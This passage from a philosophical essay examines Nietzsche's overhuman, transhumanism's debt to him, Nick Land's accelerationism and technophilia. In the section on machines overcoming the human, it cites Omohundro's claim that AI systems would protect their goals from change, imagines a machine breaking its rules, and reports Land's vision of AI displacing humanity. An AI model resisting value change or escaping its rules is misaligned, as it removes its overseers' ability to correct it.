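Nietzsche was arguing with Arthur Schopenhauer, the philosopher he had most admired as a young man, who thought that a blind will to live drives everything. Zarathustra replies that what doesn't exist cannot want anything, and what already exists has no need to strive for existence. This overlooks that a living thing can strive to go on existing, as a drowning man does. The same chapter of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* has a better argument, that living beings value many things above life. If survival were everyone's basic aim, it would be hard to explain why martyrs accept death and mountaineers risk it.

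Power here means more than ruling other people. In *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, Nietzsche defines happiness as the feeling that power is increasing and that one is overcoming resistance. A being that got everything it wanted without effort could not be happy in this sense. The same passage says that the weak should perish and that others should help them perish, so it is a mistake to read Nietzsche as a harmless advocate of self-improvement.

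As a theory of all life, the will to power explains too much. Zarathustra finds it in love, in sacrifice, and even in a servant, who obeys a stronger master in order to rule someone weaker. If both commanding and obeying confirm the theory, it is hard to imagine what behaviour would count against it.

The chapter's conclusion about values does not depend on the biology. Zarathustra says that no good and evil last for ever, because values must keep overcoming themselves, and that anyone who wants to create new values must first break the old ones. Nietzsche gives an example in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887). Christianity, he argues, taught Europeans to examine their consciences and never to lie, even to themselves. In his account, this Christian virtue of truthfulness grew over the centuries into the scientific conscience, which finally made it dishonest to believe in God. Self-overcoming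 therefore differs from improvement, which is measured by a standard that stays the same.

### Living the same life again

Nietzsche held that life always surpasses itself, but his idea of eternal recurrence kept this from implying that history steadily progresses. Eternal recurrence is the thought that everything happens again, exactly as before, an infinite number of times. The university page *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence* collects two of the main passages. In *The Gay Science*, a demon comes to someone at their loneliest moment and says they will have to live this same life again, with every pain and every sigh in the same order. Nietzsche asks whether they would curse the demon, or whether they had ever known a moment so tremendous that they would call him a god.

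In *Zarathustra*, Nietzsche comes closer to arguing for the thought. Zarathustra stops with a dwarf at a gateway called "This Moment", where one endless lane runs back into the past and another forward into the future. He asks whether, if the past is endless, everything that *can* happen must already have happened, including this conversation. Since each moment leads to everything that follows it, he reasons, it must eventually lead to itself.

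The argument works for a simple enough universe. Suppose it has only six possible states, and each state always leads to the same next one. After six steps at most, some state must recur, and the sequence then repeats for ever. But a universe with only a few things in it can still have infinitely many states. The sociologist Georg Simmel showed this in 1907 with three wheels on one axle, each with a mark on its rim. If the marks start in line and the wheels turn at speeds of 1, 2 and 1/π, the marks never line up again.

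Nietzsche tried out physical proofs of eternal recurrence in his notebooks but did not publish them. The demon's question doesn't need a proof because it tests how someone feels about their life, much as "Would you marry him again?" tests how someone feels about their marriage, even if no second wedding will happen.

Zarathustra himself nearly fails the test. In "The Convalescent" (Standard Ebooks edition), he collapses for seven days at the thought of eternal recurrence, because he realises that the small man, whom he is most tired of, will return too. His animals cheerfully tell him what he teaches: he will come back "not to a new life, or a better life, or a similar life" but to this identical one. He calls them barrel-organs for making a pretty song of it. Gary Shapiro notes in *Nietzschean Narratives* that the animals state the doctrine openly, rather than Zarathustra, its supposed teacher.

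Recurrence rules out permanent progress, but not improvement within a cycle. If the overhuman arrives, the last man and the apes will still return afterwards. Zarathustra's animals say that he will announce the overhuman again in every cycle.

Eternal recurrence also challenges a common way of justifying the past. Believers in progress often say that the suffering of earlier generations was worth it because of what came later. Someone who welcomes recurrence can't treat any period merely as a means to a later one, because they want every period back, with everyone in it. In *Ecce Homo*, his 1888 review of his own life and books, Nietzsche calls this attitude *amor fati*, the love of fate, which means wanting nothing to be different in the past, in the future or in all eternity.

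This seems to leave no reason to overcome anything. Nietzsche could answer that a person's striving is part of the fate they love, just as a sculptor can want a flawed block of marble and still want to carve it. The answer is consistent, but it makes the overhuman a poor fit for a programme of reform. In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, Hauskeller (2010) says that the overhuman differs from other people partly in being strong enough to welcome the return of everything, including pain.

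### A new species or a rare kind of person

Readers of the prologue have good reason to expect a new species. Zarathustra reminds the crowd that they came from worms and apes, and says that humans will be to the overhuman what apes are to humans, "a laughing stock or a painful embarrassment". At the end of part I he says that the way upward leads from the species to an over-species. Nearly a decade earlier, in "Schopenhauer as Educator" (1874), Nietzsche had written about a species that reaches its limits and is about to pass into a higher one.

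In that essay, Nietzsche argues that the goal of a species lies in its scattered, exceptional individuals, not in the well-being of the mass or in the members who are last to appear. He wants society to create the conditions in which such people emerge, but he doesn't conclude that humanity should evolve into something else. Knoll thinks this anticipates Nietzsche's later idea of the overhuman. Knoll also thinks Zarathustra talks about apes and ropes partly to suit his audience, a crowd who had heard of Darwin and come to watch a tightrope walker.

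In *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, Nietzsche asks which type of human being should be bred and willed into existence. He does not ask what should replace mankind in the order of living things, since "man is an end". The more valuable type, he says, has often appeared already, but only by luck. The next paragraph calls progress "merely a modern idea, which is to say, a false idea", and ranks the European of Nietzsche's day far below the European of the Renaissance. Nietzsche adds that higher individuals, and sometimes whole peoples, appear in many different places and periods, and that they are a kind of overhuman compared with mankind as a whole.

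If overhumans of a kind have already lived, the overhuman can't be a species that comes after ours. In *Ecce Homo* Nietzsche complains that "learned cattle" suspected him of Darwinism for using the word "overhuman". He adds that he once told a man to look for the overhuman in a Cesare Borgia rather than a Parsifal. Borgia was a ruthless Renaissance prince, and Parsifal is the innocent knight of Wagner's opera who learns wisdom through pity.

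These passages settle what Nietzsche thought in 1888 but leave some doubt about 1883. Zarathustra says in part II that there has never yet been an overhuman, which seems to conflict with the later claim about lucky strokes. Knoll allows that Nietzsche may at least have toyed with the idea of a higher species while writing *Zarathustra*. Even if he did, he can't have expected natural selection alone to produce it, because Zarathustra urges people in the prologue to want it.

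Nietzsche accepted that humans descend from animals, but he rejected the belief that the struggle for life improves them. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1888), he says that the weak regularly defeat the strong because they are more numerous and cleverer, by which he means more patient, cunning, disguised and self-controlled. This objection doesn't apply to Darwin, who didn't think that the best survive in any moral sense, but it does apply to many of the people who were then using Darwin's name to promise progress. It also shows how little weight Nietzsche gave intelligence in judging what is higher. In *The Antichrist*, from the same year, he writes that man is the strongest animal because he is the craftiest, and a few lines later that he is the sickliest animal and no crown of creation.

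### The body and the machine

Nietzsche thought the conscious mind was a small part of a person. In "The Despisers of the Body", another chapter of *Zarathustra* (Standard Ebooks edition), someone "awakened" says that he is entirely body and that soul is only a word for something in the body. Zarathustra calls the body a great intelligence and the conscious mind its little tool. The body makes the ego feel pain so that the ego will think about how to stop it, and this is the purpose of the ego's thinking. He says that people despise their bodies because their bodies can no longer create anything beyond themselves, and that such people are no bridge to the overhuman.

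Zamosc doubts that Zarathustra fully agrees with the awakened man. Just before the awakened man speaks, a child says "Body am I, and soul", and Zarathustra asks why people should not talk like children. The doubt is fair, since a child stands for the highest stage of the spirit elsewhere in the book. But the child doesn't suggest that the soul could leave the body. Speaking for himself in *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche says that without the nerves and senses, the "pure spirit" left over is a miscalculation.

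In the same paragraph, Nietzsche praises Descartes for daring to call animals machines, and says that people understand man only so far as they have understood him as a machine too. So he had no principled reason to deny that engineers could build something alive, though he would have denied that they could do it by extracting only the thinking.

The actual machines he wrote about were steam engines, looms and printing presses, and he judged them mainly by their effect on people. In section 218 of *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880), he says that a machine teaches crowds of people to work together, each doing one thing, which provides a model for political parties and armies but does not teach anyone to govern himself. In section 220 he observes that inventing a machine takes great intelligence and tending one takes almost none. He adds that machines make people busy and uniform without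 giving them any urge to become better, and that the boredom eventually makes them long for idleness. In section 288 he regrets that a machine-made thing has none of its maker's pride or faults. Buying a chair from a carpenter used to honour the carpenter, he says, but people now live among anonymous goods, and he warns them against giving up too much for easier work.

These remarks are shrewd about factories, but Nietzsche assumes that people will always have to tend the machines. He called industrial workers "factory slaves" and thought that high culture required some kind of slavery, yet according to Knoll, he seems not to have considered that automation might make the slaves unnecessary. Aristotle had considered this more than two thousand years earlier, when he wrote that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

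By 1887 Nietzsche sounded more ambivalent. In the third essay of the *Genealogy*, section 9, he describes the violence that people do to nature with machines and "unscrupulous" engineering as hubris, the Greek word for arrogance that offends the gods. He also says that people experiment on themselves as they would never experiment on animals. But he attributes the hubris to modern life so far as it is strong, not weak, and adds that all good things were once bad things, so the passage is not a simple complaint, though critics of technology like to quote it. Babich, in *Nietzsche's Post-Human Imperative*, applies another of his phrases, "machinists and bridge builders of the future", to people who now expect to make themselves into gods. Nietzsche had used it in *Beyond Good and Evil* as faint praise for a tough, hard-working breed with only rough work to do.

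Nietzsche directly connects machines with the overhuman in only one place, an unpublished note from the autumn of 1887. He expects a single economy to cover the earth and turn mankind into a vast clockwork of ever smaller and better-fitted wheels. He wants a counter-movement to produce a richer kind of person who will use this clockwork as a base, and he says the word *Übermensch* is his image for this type.

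### Whether a machine could overcome the human

In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche asks which type of *human* to want, so a machine cannot be the overhuman in that sense. But if the overhuman is any being to whom humans look as apes look to us, as *Zarathustra* suggests, a sufficiently superior machine might seem to qualify.

Superior ability is not enough to overcome the human in Zarathustra's sense, though. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and soon played far better than any person, but it never questioned whether winning at chess was worth doing. Good's self-improving machines could likewise improve without limit and still overcome nothing in this sense, since each could design a cleverer successor with exactly the same goal.

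Zarathustra's speech on the three transformations of the spirit describes what else overcoming the human requires. The spirit begins as a camel, which kneels to take on the heaviest load. It then becomes a lion and fights a dragon with "Thou shalt" written on every scale. The lion can free itself from the old values but cannot create new ones, so it must become a child, who begins again and plays. A machine that faithfully follows the values its developers trained into it is a camel, and it remains one if they retrain it with different values. A machine that broke its rules to pursue a fixed goal more freely would look like a lion, but it would still be bound by that goal.

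Self-overcoming therefore seems to need a self that changes its own values, and there is reason to expect advanced machines to avoid this. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with a goal will usually protect that goal from change, because a future version with different aims would not pursue the present one. Such a machine might be brilliant and very dangerous, but it would share the last man's main defect of being unable to despise itself.

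Someone may object that nobody could meet this demand. To reject a value, one needs a standard to judge it by. If that standard stays fixed, one's deepest value has not changed, and if it changes too, one needs a further standard to explain why the change was not an accident. Nietzsche's answer, as far as he has one, is that a person has no single deepest value. Zarathustra calls the body "a war and a peace, a flock and a shepherd", and one drive can turn against another that once dominated it, as truthfulness turned against faith. The self that does the overcoming is then the whole collection of drives, not a soul or a conscious ego. Nothing in Nietzsche shows that such a self requires a biological body, and a machine could have one if it had many drives that really conflicted and had to live with the results of changing which of them dominated.

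But a machine like that would be overcoming itself, not necessarily the human. In the vision of the gateway, Zarathustra comes upon a young shepherd choking on a black snake that has crawled into his throat. Zarathustra cannot pull it out, so he shouts to the shepherd to bite off its head. The shepherd bites, spits the head away and jumps up laughing, "no longer man" but transfigured. He has the same body as before, and nobody else could have done the biting for him. If engineers built a new being from scratch and it took over the world, the human would be in the tightrope walker's position, not the shepherd's.

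The machine with the best claim to be the overhuman would start with our values, as an uploaded person would and a system trained on human writing might, and then find them inadequate for reasons that grew out of those values. Its builders could claim to be the inventors Zarathustra loves, who build the overhuman's house. But he loves them for accepting their own going under, and says nothing about imposing it on everyone else.

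The motives of those building a successor would also matter. Zarathustra thinks as badly of people as McCulloch did, who was content to let machines replace them, but he later describes his disgust at them as a snake in his throat. He recovers only when he can want all of life to recur, including the small man, and someone who builds a successor to get rid of people has not reached that point.

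## Whether transhumanism descends from Nietzsche

Max More included Nietzsche's call to overcome the human in the founding texts of modern transhumanism, but Nick Bostrom thinks the movement has little in common with Nietzsche. Both can be right, because Nietzsche may have influenced people he would not have agreed with. Marx, for example, learned a great deal from Hegel but rejected his central doctrine. People also sometimes have the same idea without having read each other.

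Bostrom gave the subject only a few sentences in his 2005 history of the movement. He thought Nietzsche had in mind "soaring personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals", not technological transformation. He admitted "some surface-level similarities", but judged that transhumanism probably has at least as much in common with the English liberal and utilitarian John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche. He cited its Enlightenment roots, its emphasis on individual liberty and its concern for the welfare of all humans and other sentient beings.

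Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher who sympathises with the movement, replied in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism* (2009) that the similarities are fundamental. Nietzsche and the transhumanists both deny that human nature or values are fixed, and both respect science and critical thinking. Nietzsche also thinks that every living thing wants power, and Sorgner infers that anyone who wants power has a reason to enhance themselves. Michael Hauskeller, Max More and others soon joined the dispute. By the time the historian Elise Bohan surveyed it in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism: Much Ado About Nothing?*, it had produced at least eighteen articles and book chapters.

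### Who had read Nietzsche

The best evidence of influence is More's testimony. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, More (2010) says "with complete confidence" that Nietzsche influenced transhumanism, because Nietzsche influenced him. His 1990 essay on transhumanism challenges religious believers with Zarathustra's question "What have you done to overcome him?" It also adopts Nietzsche's view that nihilism, the collapse of belief in any values, is only a transitional stage. More says his principle of self-transformation draws above all on Zarathustra's speech about self-overcoming. He opened a 1994 conference talk with Nietzsche's remark that courage means attacking one's own convictions.

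More was writing twenty years after the event, but his memory is not the only evidence, because the quotations appear in the early texts. Bohan also sees Nietzsche's influence in the style of these texts. The 1990 essay ends with "No more gods, no more faith, no more timid holding back", and the extropians, like Nietzsche, were fond of italics, exclamation marks and insults to the state.

Bohan nevertheless calls Nietzsche only a "weak proto-transhumanist". She thinks his direct influence has been firmly established only in More's case, and that More doesn't speak for the whole movement. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* supports her second point, describing Bostrom and Kurzweil as more influential than More and at odds with some of his core tenets.

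Transhumanism may have a second direct line of descent from Nietzsche through Robert Ettinger, who launched the cryonics movement. Ettinger published *Man into Superman* in 1972, sixteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Brett Carollo (2022), in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism: A Reassessment*, says that Ettinger acknowledged a direct debt to Nietzsche. But the detail Carollo gives is that Ettinger credited Nietzsche with popularising the word "superman", which doesn't show that Ettinger drew on Nietzsche's ideas.

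Carollo makes a larger claim, which doesn't depend on whether particular transhumanists read Nietzsche. He argues that Nietzsche made transhumanism thinkable by destroying the belief in a fixed human essence and by turning the old mystical wish to become a god into a project for this world. He adds, correctly, that influence does not require an accurate reading. The Nazis used Nietzsche although he despised antisemites, and a historian of Nazism can't leave him out just because they misunderstood him.

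An influence this broad could also have come from other people. Darwin had already given educated Europeans good reason to think that the human species was not permanent. Carollo himself traces the wish for godhood back to Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian hero who tried to escape death. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, arguing from biology and engineering, predicted artificial wombs and largely mechanical bodies. Without Nietzsche, the extropians would have had different slogans, but they would probably have wanted the same technologies.

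Transhumanists who learned from Nietzsche might have had reasons to keep quiet about it. In *Beyond Humanism*, Sorgner (2010) suggests that Bostrom's real motive was to protect the movement from Nietzsche's reputation as a forerunner of the Nazis. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already linked supporters of genetic enhancement with Nietzschean fantasies of breeding. Sorgner may be right, and if so, the lack of acknowledgements is only weak evidence that transhumanists owe nothing to Nietzsche. But it is not evidence that they owe him anything, and Bostrom's motive does not affect whether his reasons for preferring Mill are good.

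### Technology and education

Everyone in the dispute agrees that Nietzsche never proposed technology as a way to produce the overhuman. But Sorgner argues that Nietzsche would probably have approved of genetic enhancement, because he approved of education and the two are similar procedures. In both, parents make decisions for a child too young to decide. Habermas had objected that a person can later undo the effects of an upbringing but not those of a genetic choice. Sorgner disputes both claims. If deaf parents choose to have a deaf child, a surgeon may later be able to give that child an implant, and nobody can completely unlearn a mother tongue.

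This argument is a decent reply to Habermas, but it represents Nietzsche's views poorly. The education Nietzsche admired makes pupils struggle against themselves, which an embryo can't do.

Nietzsche's remarks about breeding are better evidence. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he wants the philosophers of the future to undertake "breeding and cultivation" and so end the "gruesome rule of chance" over human history. Horvath and Lovász (2025), in *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, reject Sorgner's reading but admit that the eugenic implications of such passages are hard to avoid. Knoll adds that Josef Paneth, a scientist Nietzsche knew, lent him a book by Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics. So Nietzsche might well have approved of choosing children's genes. But he imagined philosophers directing the process, while most transhumanists want parents to choose for themselves and regard state eugenics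 as a disgrace.

Sorgner also thinks Nietzsche expected a new species. On his reading, once there are enough "higher humans" such as Goethe, several couples will give birth to overhumans at about the same time. The overhuman would then resemble the posthuman of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who thought "transhumans", or transitional humans, would lead to a new kind of being. Knoll's case against the new species is stronger, for the reasons Nietzsche gave in 1888. In a notebook entry from that spring, headed "Anti-Darwin", Nietzsche also wrote that humanity as a species is not progressing, and that higher types appear but do not last.

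### Happiness and equality

Nietzsche's view of happiness conflicts with some transhumanists' views more than with others'. The utilitarian David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering and give everyone lifelong well-being. Nietzsche wrote that "Man does not strive for pleasure; only the Englishman does", and he called Mill a blockhead. Hauskeller concludes that Nietzsche and the transhumanists want different things. Transhumanists mostly value what other people value, such as health, long life and close relationships, while Nietzsche wanted to overturn existing values and said that improving mankind was the last thing he would promise.

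Sorgner replies that Bostrom's ideal is the well-rounded Renaissance genius, who never stops refining himself. That takes effort, so the ideal differs from the last man's life of comfort. The reply is fair to Bostrom but doesn't cover Pearce. Pearce could say that people who felt wonderful would strive harder than we do, so they wouldn't be last men either. Nietzsche would still have objected, because he thought that great suffering had produced everything great in human beings.

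Nietzsche and the transhumanists disagree more deeply about equality. Nietzsche called "equal rights for everyone" a poisonous doctrine and blamed it on the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God. Transhumanists generally want enhancement to be available to everyone. Knoll still counts Nietzsche as a precursor, though an "anti-egalitarian and aristocratic" one, and doesn't think the difference is crucial. That is hard to accept, because on Knoll's own account Nietzsche thought mankind's whole task was to produce great individuals. A movement that aims to benefit everybody has a different purpose, even if it uses the same means.

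More proposes a compromise in which a utilitarian transhumanist has a duty to uplift other people, while a Nietzschean one has no such duty but may do so anyway, out of overflowing strength.

Transhumanism might produce a Nietzschean society without aiming to. Sorgner concedes that Nietzsche wanted a society of two classes, in which most people work so that a few can create culture. He warns that an overly libertarian transhumanism could also divide people into those with better genes and those without. Babich expects enhancements to go to those who can pay, as the best medical care and schooling already do. She doesn't think this would make transhumanism Nietzschean, because the rare qualities Nietzsche admired can't be bought. If everyone did get the same upgrades, she thinks humanity would be flattened, and people would wait for next year's model as they now wait for a new phone.

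### The body and death

Hauskeller's other objections concern the body and death. Many transhumanists think that a person's mind is what matters and that it could move to a computer, whereas Nietzsche denied that the mind is distinct from the body. Sorgner answers that most transhumanists also regard the mind as a product of evolution, not as something from a higher world. That is true, but Moravec also believed that minds evolved, and he still wanted to preserve the mental process and discard the brain. He and Nietzsche disagree about whether thinking can continue outside the body that does it. A transhumanist who only wants a stronger body doesn't disagree with Nietzsche on this point.

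Nietzsche also mocked the idea of granting immortality "to every Peter and Paul". Sorgner says that Nietzsche was attacking only the Christian afterlife, whereas transhumanists want longer lives in this world. But Hauskeller also cites Zarathustra's complaint that many people die too late, which is about life in this world.

Babich thinks that enhancement has the wrong motive. She says it is about "self-preservation, self-assertion, self-advancement", so it strengthens the self that Nietzsche wanted people to go beyond. Her criticism fits cryonics well, since customers who pay to have their heads frozen hope to wake up as themselves. It fits More less well, because he says that by self-assertion he means striving to become who you are, not an existing self trying to preserve itself.

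### Progress without eternal recurrence

More deliberately left out eternal recurrence, Nietzsche's idea that everything happens again without end. He calls it bizarre metaphysics and objects that Nietzsche used it to deny progress, an idea transhumanists can't give up. He adds that Nietzsche distrusted philosophical systems and so could hardly complain if people picked and chose among his thoughts. This is a reasonable defence of More's borrowing, because taking one idea from a philosopher doesn't oblige anyone to take the rest. But leaving out recurrence weakens any claim that More's transhumanism agrees with Nietzsche, who said that recurrence was the basic idea of *Zarathustra*.

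In 2010 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that posthumans can become real but overhumans can't, because Nietzsche wrote of an "infinite distance" between humans and overhumans. He also thought an overhuman would be satisfied with life and so need no improvement. Sorgner takes the infinite distance as a metaphor, and points out that someone can say yes to a moment and still want to do more, as a composer can love the symphony she has just finished and begin another.

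The philosopher Paul Loeb goes further than either of them and says that transhumanists can't make progress without eternal recurrence. He starts from Zarathustra's complaint that the will is powerless over the past and takes revenge on life because of it. Loeb's solution, as Zamosc explains it, is a skill called prospective memory. Someone who knows that everything recurs can plant messages in the mind of their younger self. They can't change what happened, but they can come to see it as partly the work of their present will, and so stop feeling helpless about it.

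Zamosc agrees that transhumanists need the doctrine but thinks this skill would make matters worse. A man who regrets betraying a friend would learn that he had also sent himself a warning, and that it had done no good. Zamosc's own answer is that the man can go on hating what he did while loving the creative will that was at work in his past, and that this love lets him carry something forward. Zamosc doubts a technological intervention could teach anyone to do that.

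Neither philosopher shows that the technology depends on the doctrine. A treatment that adds fifty healthy years to a life works whether or not the patient has come to terms with the past. But both show that More's version leaves a problem unsolved, and longer lives may make it worse, since people who live for five hundred years will have far more to regret.

Horvath and Lovász base their argument on *amor fati*, the love of fate. They say that a person who accepts everything as it is, including suffering, can't also want to redesign human nature, and that Sorgner ignores this side of Nietzsche. The charge of selective reading is fair, but their conclusion is too strong. If loving fate forbade people to change things, it would also have forbidden Nietzsche's campaign against Christianity. Loving fate does rule out the common transhumanist feeling that ageing and death are an outrage that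 should never have happened to anyone.

### From Nietzsche to Nick Land

Another line of descent from Nietzsche, through French philosophy, bears more directly on machines that replace people than these disputes do. In 1887 Nietzsche wrote in a notebook that nobody could stop the levelling of Europeans and that people should even speed it up. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari took up the idea of speeding up the process in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), where they wondered whether the revolutionary path was to go further into the market instead of withdrawing from it. The critic Benjamin Noys later called this kind of thinking "accelerationism", and according to the art journal e-flux, he meant the term as a criticism.

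Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, is the main figure in these discussions. He wrote about Nietzsche in his book on Georges Bataille (1992) and in the essay "Shamanic Nietzsche" (1995). Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes his central project as a three-decade study of capitalism, artificial intelligence and the limits of human agency. His 1990s essays describe capitalism as a process through which an artificial intelligence assembles itself, using people only for as long as it needs them. In "Meltdown" (1994), he wrote without regret that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

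Land began close to the critical posthumanists. According to Triple Ampersand (2025), his early work connects machines with women, immigrants and others whom humanism had treated as outsiders, and presents them all as agents of the future. His later work moved to the right. Spike Art Magazine says he rejects both democracy and humanism in favour of rule by technology itself.

In his 2026 Aeon essay, *The No-Human Future*, the philosopher Vincent Lê separates Land from two groups that use the accelerationist label. These are terrorists who hope to destroy the existing order and build a white state in its place, and technologists who expect machines to create something close to paradise for humanity. Lê thinks both are wrong because they treat acceleration as a means to something that people want, whereas for Land it serves nobody. Mind Matters' *There Is No Human Future, Dude… and That's Good!*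 (2026) draws the contrast with transhumanism clearly by describing a no-human future in place of a transhuman one.

Land's ideas have spread to people who don't share his conclusion. *Superhuman Fantasies* points out that the investor Marc Andreessen took the term "techno-capital machine" from Land and uses it for markets that drive endless growth. Andreessen promises that intelligent machines will augment intelligent humans, although in Land's story the humans do not survive.

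In a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", Land also argued that a machine that uses its intelligence only to become more intelligent will outcompete any machine that spends effort on something else, so in the long run the surviving minds will all pursue intelligence for its own sake. He was replying to Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so that a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paper clips. Land's argument resembles Nietzsche's belief that life strives for growth more than for survival, except that Land puts intelligence where Nietzsche put power.

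The argument proves less than Land thinks, because competition would favour machines that improve themselves but would not determine what goal the improvement serves. Suppose two people save every penny they can, one because she loves money and the other because he wants to build a hospital. Their bank balances are the same for thirty years, and he falls behind only when he starts to build. A machine whose goal was to make paper clips could likewise spend centuries improving itself and start making them once it had no rivals left.

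Nietzsche hoped that a stronger kind of person would use the levelled mass of people as a base, but Land gives that role to the machine. Land's process also needs nobody's consent, whereas Zarathustra begs his listeners to will the overhuman.

Keith Ansell-Pearson, who also taught philosophy at Warwick, used Nietzsche to argue against such stories in *Viroid Life* (1997). He criticised writers who present technology as the next phase of natural evolution, because they make modern capitalism look like a law of nature. According to Zamosc, he also regards modern transhumanism as a form of what Nietzsche called the ascetic ideal, the denial of life in the name of something purer. On this view, the "improved" human being is weaker and flatter.

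Sorgner objects that the ascetic ideal looks to another world, and that most transhumanists believe only in this one. Zamosc doesn't think this clears them. Zarathustra warns a young man about noble people who lost their highest hopes and became libertines, and Zamosc suspects that many plans for enhancement are the same pursuit of pleasure with better technology. That may be true of some people who buy enhancements. The charge of asceticism seems to fit Land better, since he shows no interest in pleasure and looks forward to a world without human bodies.

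### Roots and forecasts

Nietzsche gave the extropians much of their language and some of their attitude to religion and values, and he is one of several sources of Land's accelerationism. Nobody has shown that transhumanists got their main proposals from him. The prophecy about machines is older than his work, since Samuel Butler published his letter in June 1863, when Nietzsche was eighteen and still at school. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the design of machines and does not depend on a philosophy of overcoming.

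Descent from Nietzsche would not make transhumanism's forecast about machine intelligence any more likely to come true. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it. Nietzsche knew nothing about computers and gave no reason to expect them to outthink people. His contempt for the idea of progress is not evidence against the forecast either, since machines could surpass people even if the world were getting worse.

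Nietzsche's influence could still affect what happens, because people who have learned from him, or from Land, to see humanity as a bridge to something else may work harder to build whatever comes next. A forecast of what people will build depends partly on how many want to build it.

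## Technophilia, the love of technology

Technophilia is the love of technology for its own sake, beyond what its uses justify, and it is one reason people build machines. Volunteers in Britain spend their weekends restoring steam locomotives that nobody needs for transport, and most people find this charming. Critics of transhumanism use the word less kindly. Bendle, for example, connects technophilia with a hope of salvation through machines, and it is natural to suspect that such a love lies behind the prophecy that machines will replace people.

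Technophilia is easy to confuse with optimism, determinism or solutionism about technology, but people can hold any of these views without loving technology. An optimist expects technology to do more good than harm. A determinist doubts that people can steer it. A solutionist, in the sense popularized by the writer Evgeny Morozov, believes that every problem has a technical fix. A health minister may be very optimistic about a malaria vaccine, yet be just as pleased if malaria disappeared without one. The French thinker Jacques Ellul came close to determinism and was horrified by the future he foresaw.

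People can also love a technology they expect to do harm. In 1949 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but he changed his mind when he saw a better design. He told a government hearing in 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and only afterwards argue about what to do with it.

A good test for technophilia is whether someone would still want the technology if it served no human end. Pleasure complicates the test, because it is a human end, and a man who likes looking at locomotives gets pleasure from them. But he gets that pleasure because he loves locomotives, and he would probably be offended if someone offered him a pill that produced the same feeling. A much stricter test is whether he would want the locomotives to keep running after the last human had died. Few railway enthusiasts seem to care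 about that, but successionists want something similar.

### A car in a ditch

The Italian poet Marinetti was clearly a technophile in the ordinary sense. His *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism* (1909) launched an art movement from the front page of a Paris newspaper. In it, he describes staying up all night with his friends until they heard cars roaring under the windows. They went out to the "three snorting beasts" and stroked them. He drove off at great speed, swerved to avoid two cyclists and landed upside down in a ditch full of factory waste, which delighted him. He writes that when some fishermen hauled the car out, it left its "heavy framework of good sense and its soft upholstery of comfort" in the mud.

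Marinetti valued the car for its beauty rather than as a means of transport. He thought a racing car more beautiful than the *Victory of Samothrace*, the ancient Greek statue in the Louvre, and he promised to fight "every opportunistic or utilitarian cowardice". His love of technology did not depend on whether it benefited anyone, and in the same list of demands he glorified war and scorn for women. He later supported Mussolini.

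Yet Marinetti did not predict that machines would outthink people. The machines in his manifesto are fast and loud, and a man always controls them. He did look forward to his own obsolescence, but he expected younger artists to replace him. He wrote that he wanted them to throw the Futurists away "like useless manuscripts" when the Futurists reached forty. By 1912 he was imagining a mechanical man with replaceable parts, which is closer to a posthuman, though he was still more interested in its strength than in its intelligence.

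### Extropians and Californians

Max More and his fellow extropians were also great enthusiasts. They took their name from "extropy", their term for the opposite of entropy, which measures disorder in physics. An early version of More's *Extropian Principles* listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which members remembered as BEST DO IT SO. In a 1994 *Wired* article, Ed Regis described their special handshake, which ended with both people shooting their hands into the air. More was born Max O'Connor and chose his new surname to remind himself to keep improving.

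The extropian principles still do not express a love of technology for its own sake. In a later version, More described technologies as effective means of improving life and expressly denied that they were ends in themselves. The extropians wanted longer lives, sharper minds and less government, and would presumably have accepted a way of getting them without technology. More valued machines because they would help intelligence and life expand, though boundless expansion itself sounds more like something people want for its own sake, since there is never enough of it.

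Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, described the culture around the extropians in "The Californian Ideology" (1995). They thought the West Coast computer industry had combined the free spirit of the hippies with the yuppies' appetite for business through a shared faith in the liberating power of computers. Some Californians expected computer networks to become a place where citizens could debate as equals, and others expected them to become a perfect market. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that the American government, which both groups hoped to do without, had paid for much of the technology, including the early internet.

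This faith is mostly optimism. Someone who loves computers because they will set people free has a reason to stop loving them if they don't. Barbrook and Cameron also mocked the extropians for dreaming of leaving their flesh behind and becoming living machines. But even in this unfriendly account, the extropians are drawn to the idea because they want to be immortal, and few aims are more human than wanting not to die.

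### Kevin Warwick's upgrade

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, tried to become part machine. In 1998 a doctor put a chip in his arm for nine days that opened doors and turned on lights as he walked around his department, though a pass card could have done the same. In 2002 surgeons connected a hundred electrodes to a nerve in his left arm, and from New York he opened and closed a robot hand in Reading. His wife Irena had electrodes put in her arm too, and he could feel a pulse when she closed her hand.

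Electrodes like those in the second experiment might help people with damaged nerves, but Warwick's nerves were healthy. He began a 2000 article for *Wired* with the words "I was born human. But this was an accident of fate", an attitude Günther Anders would probably have called Promethean shame.

In *March of the Machines* (1997), Warwick predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people and take over. He later presented implants as a way for people to keep up. Although he surely liked machines long before he wrote the book, his wish for an upgrade came at least partly from this forecast, so that wish can't fully explain why he made it.

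### Andreessen's manifesto

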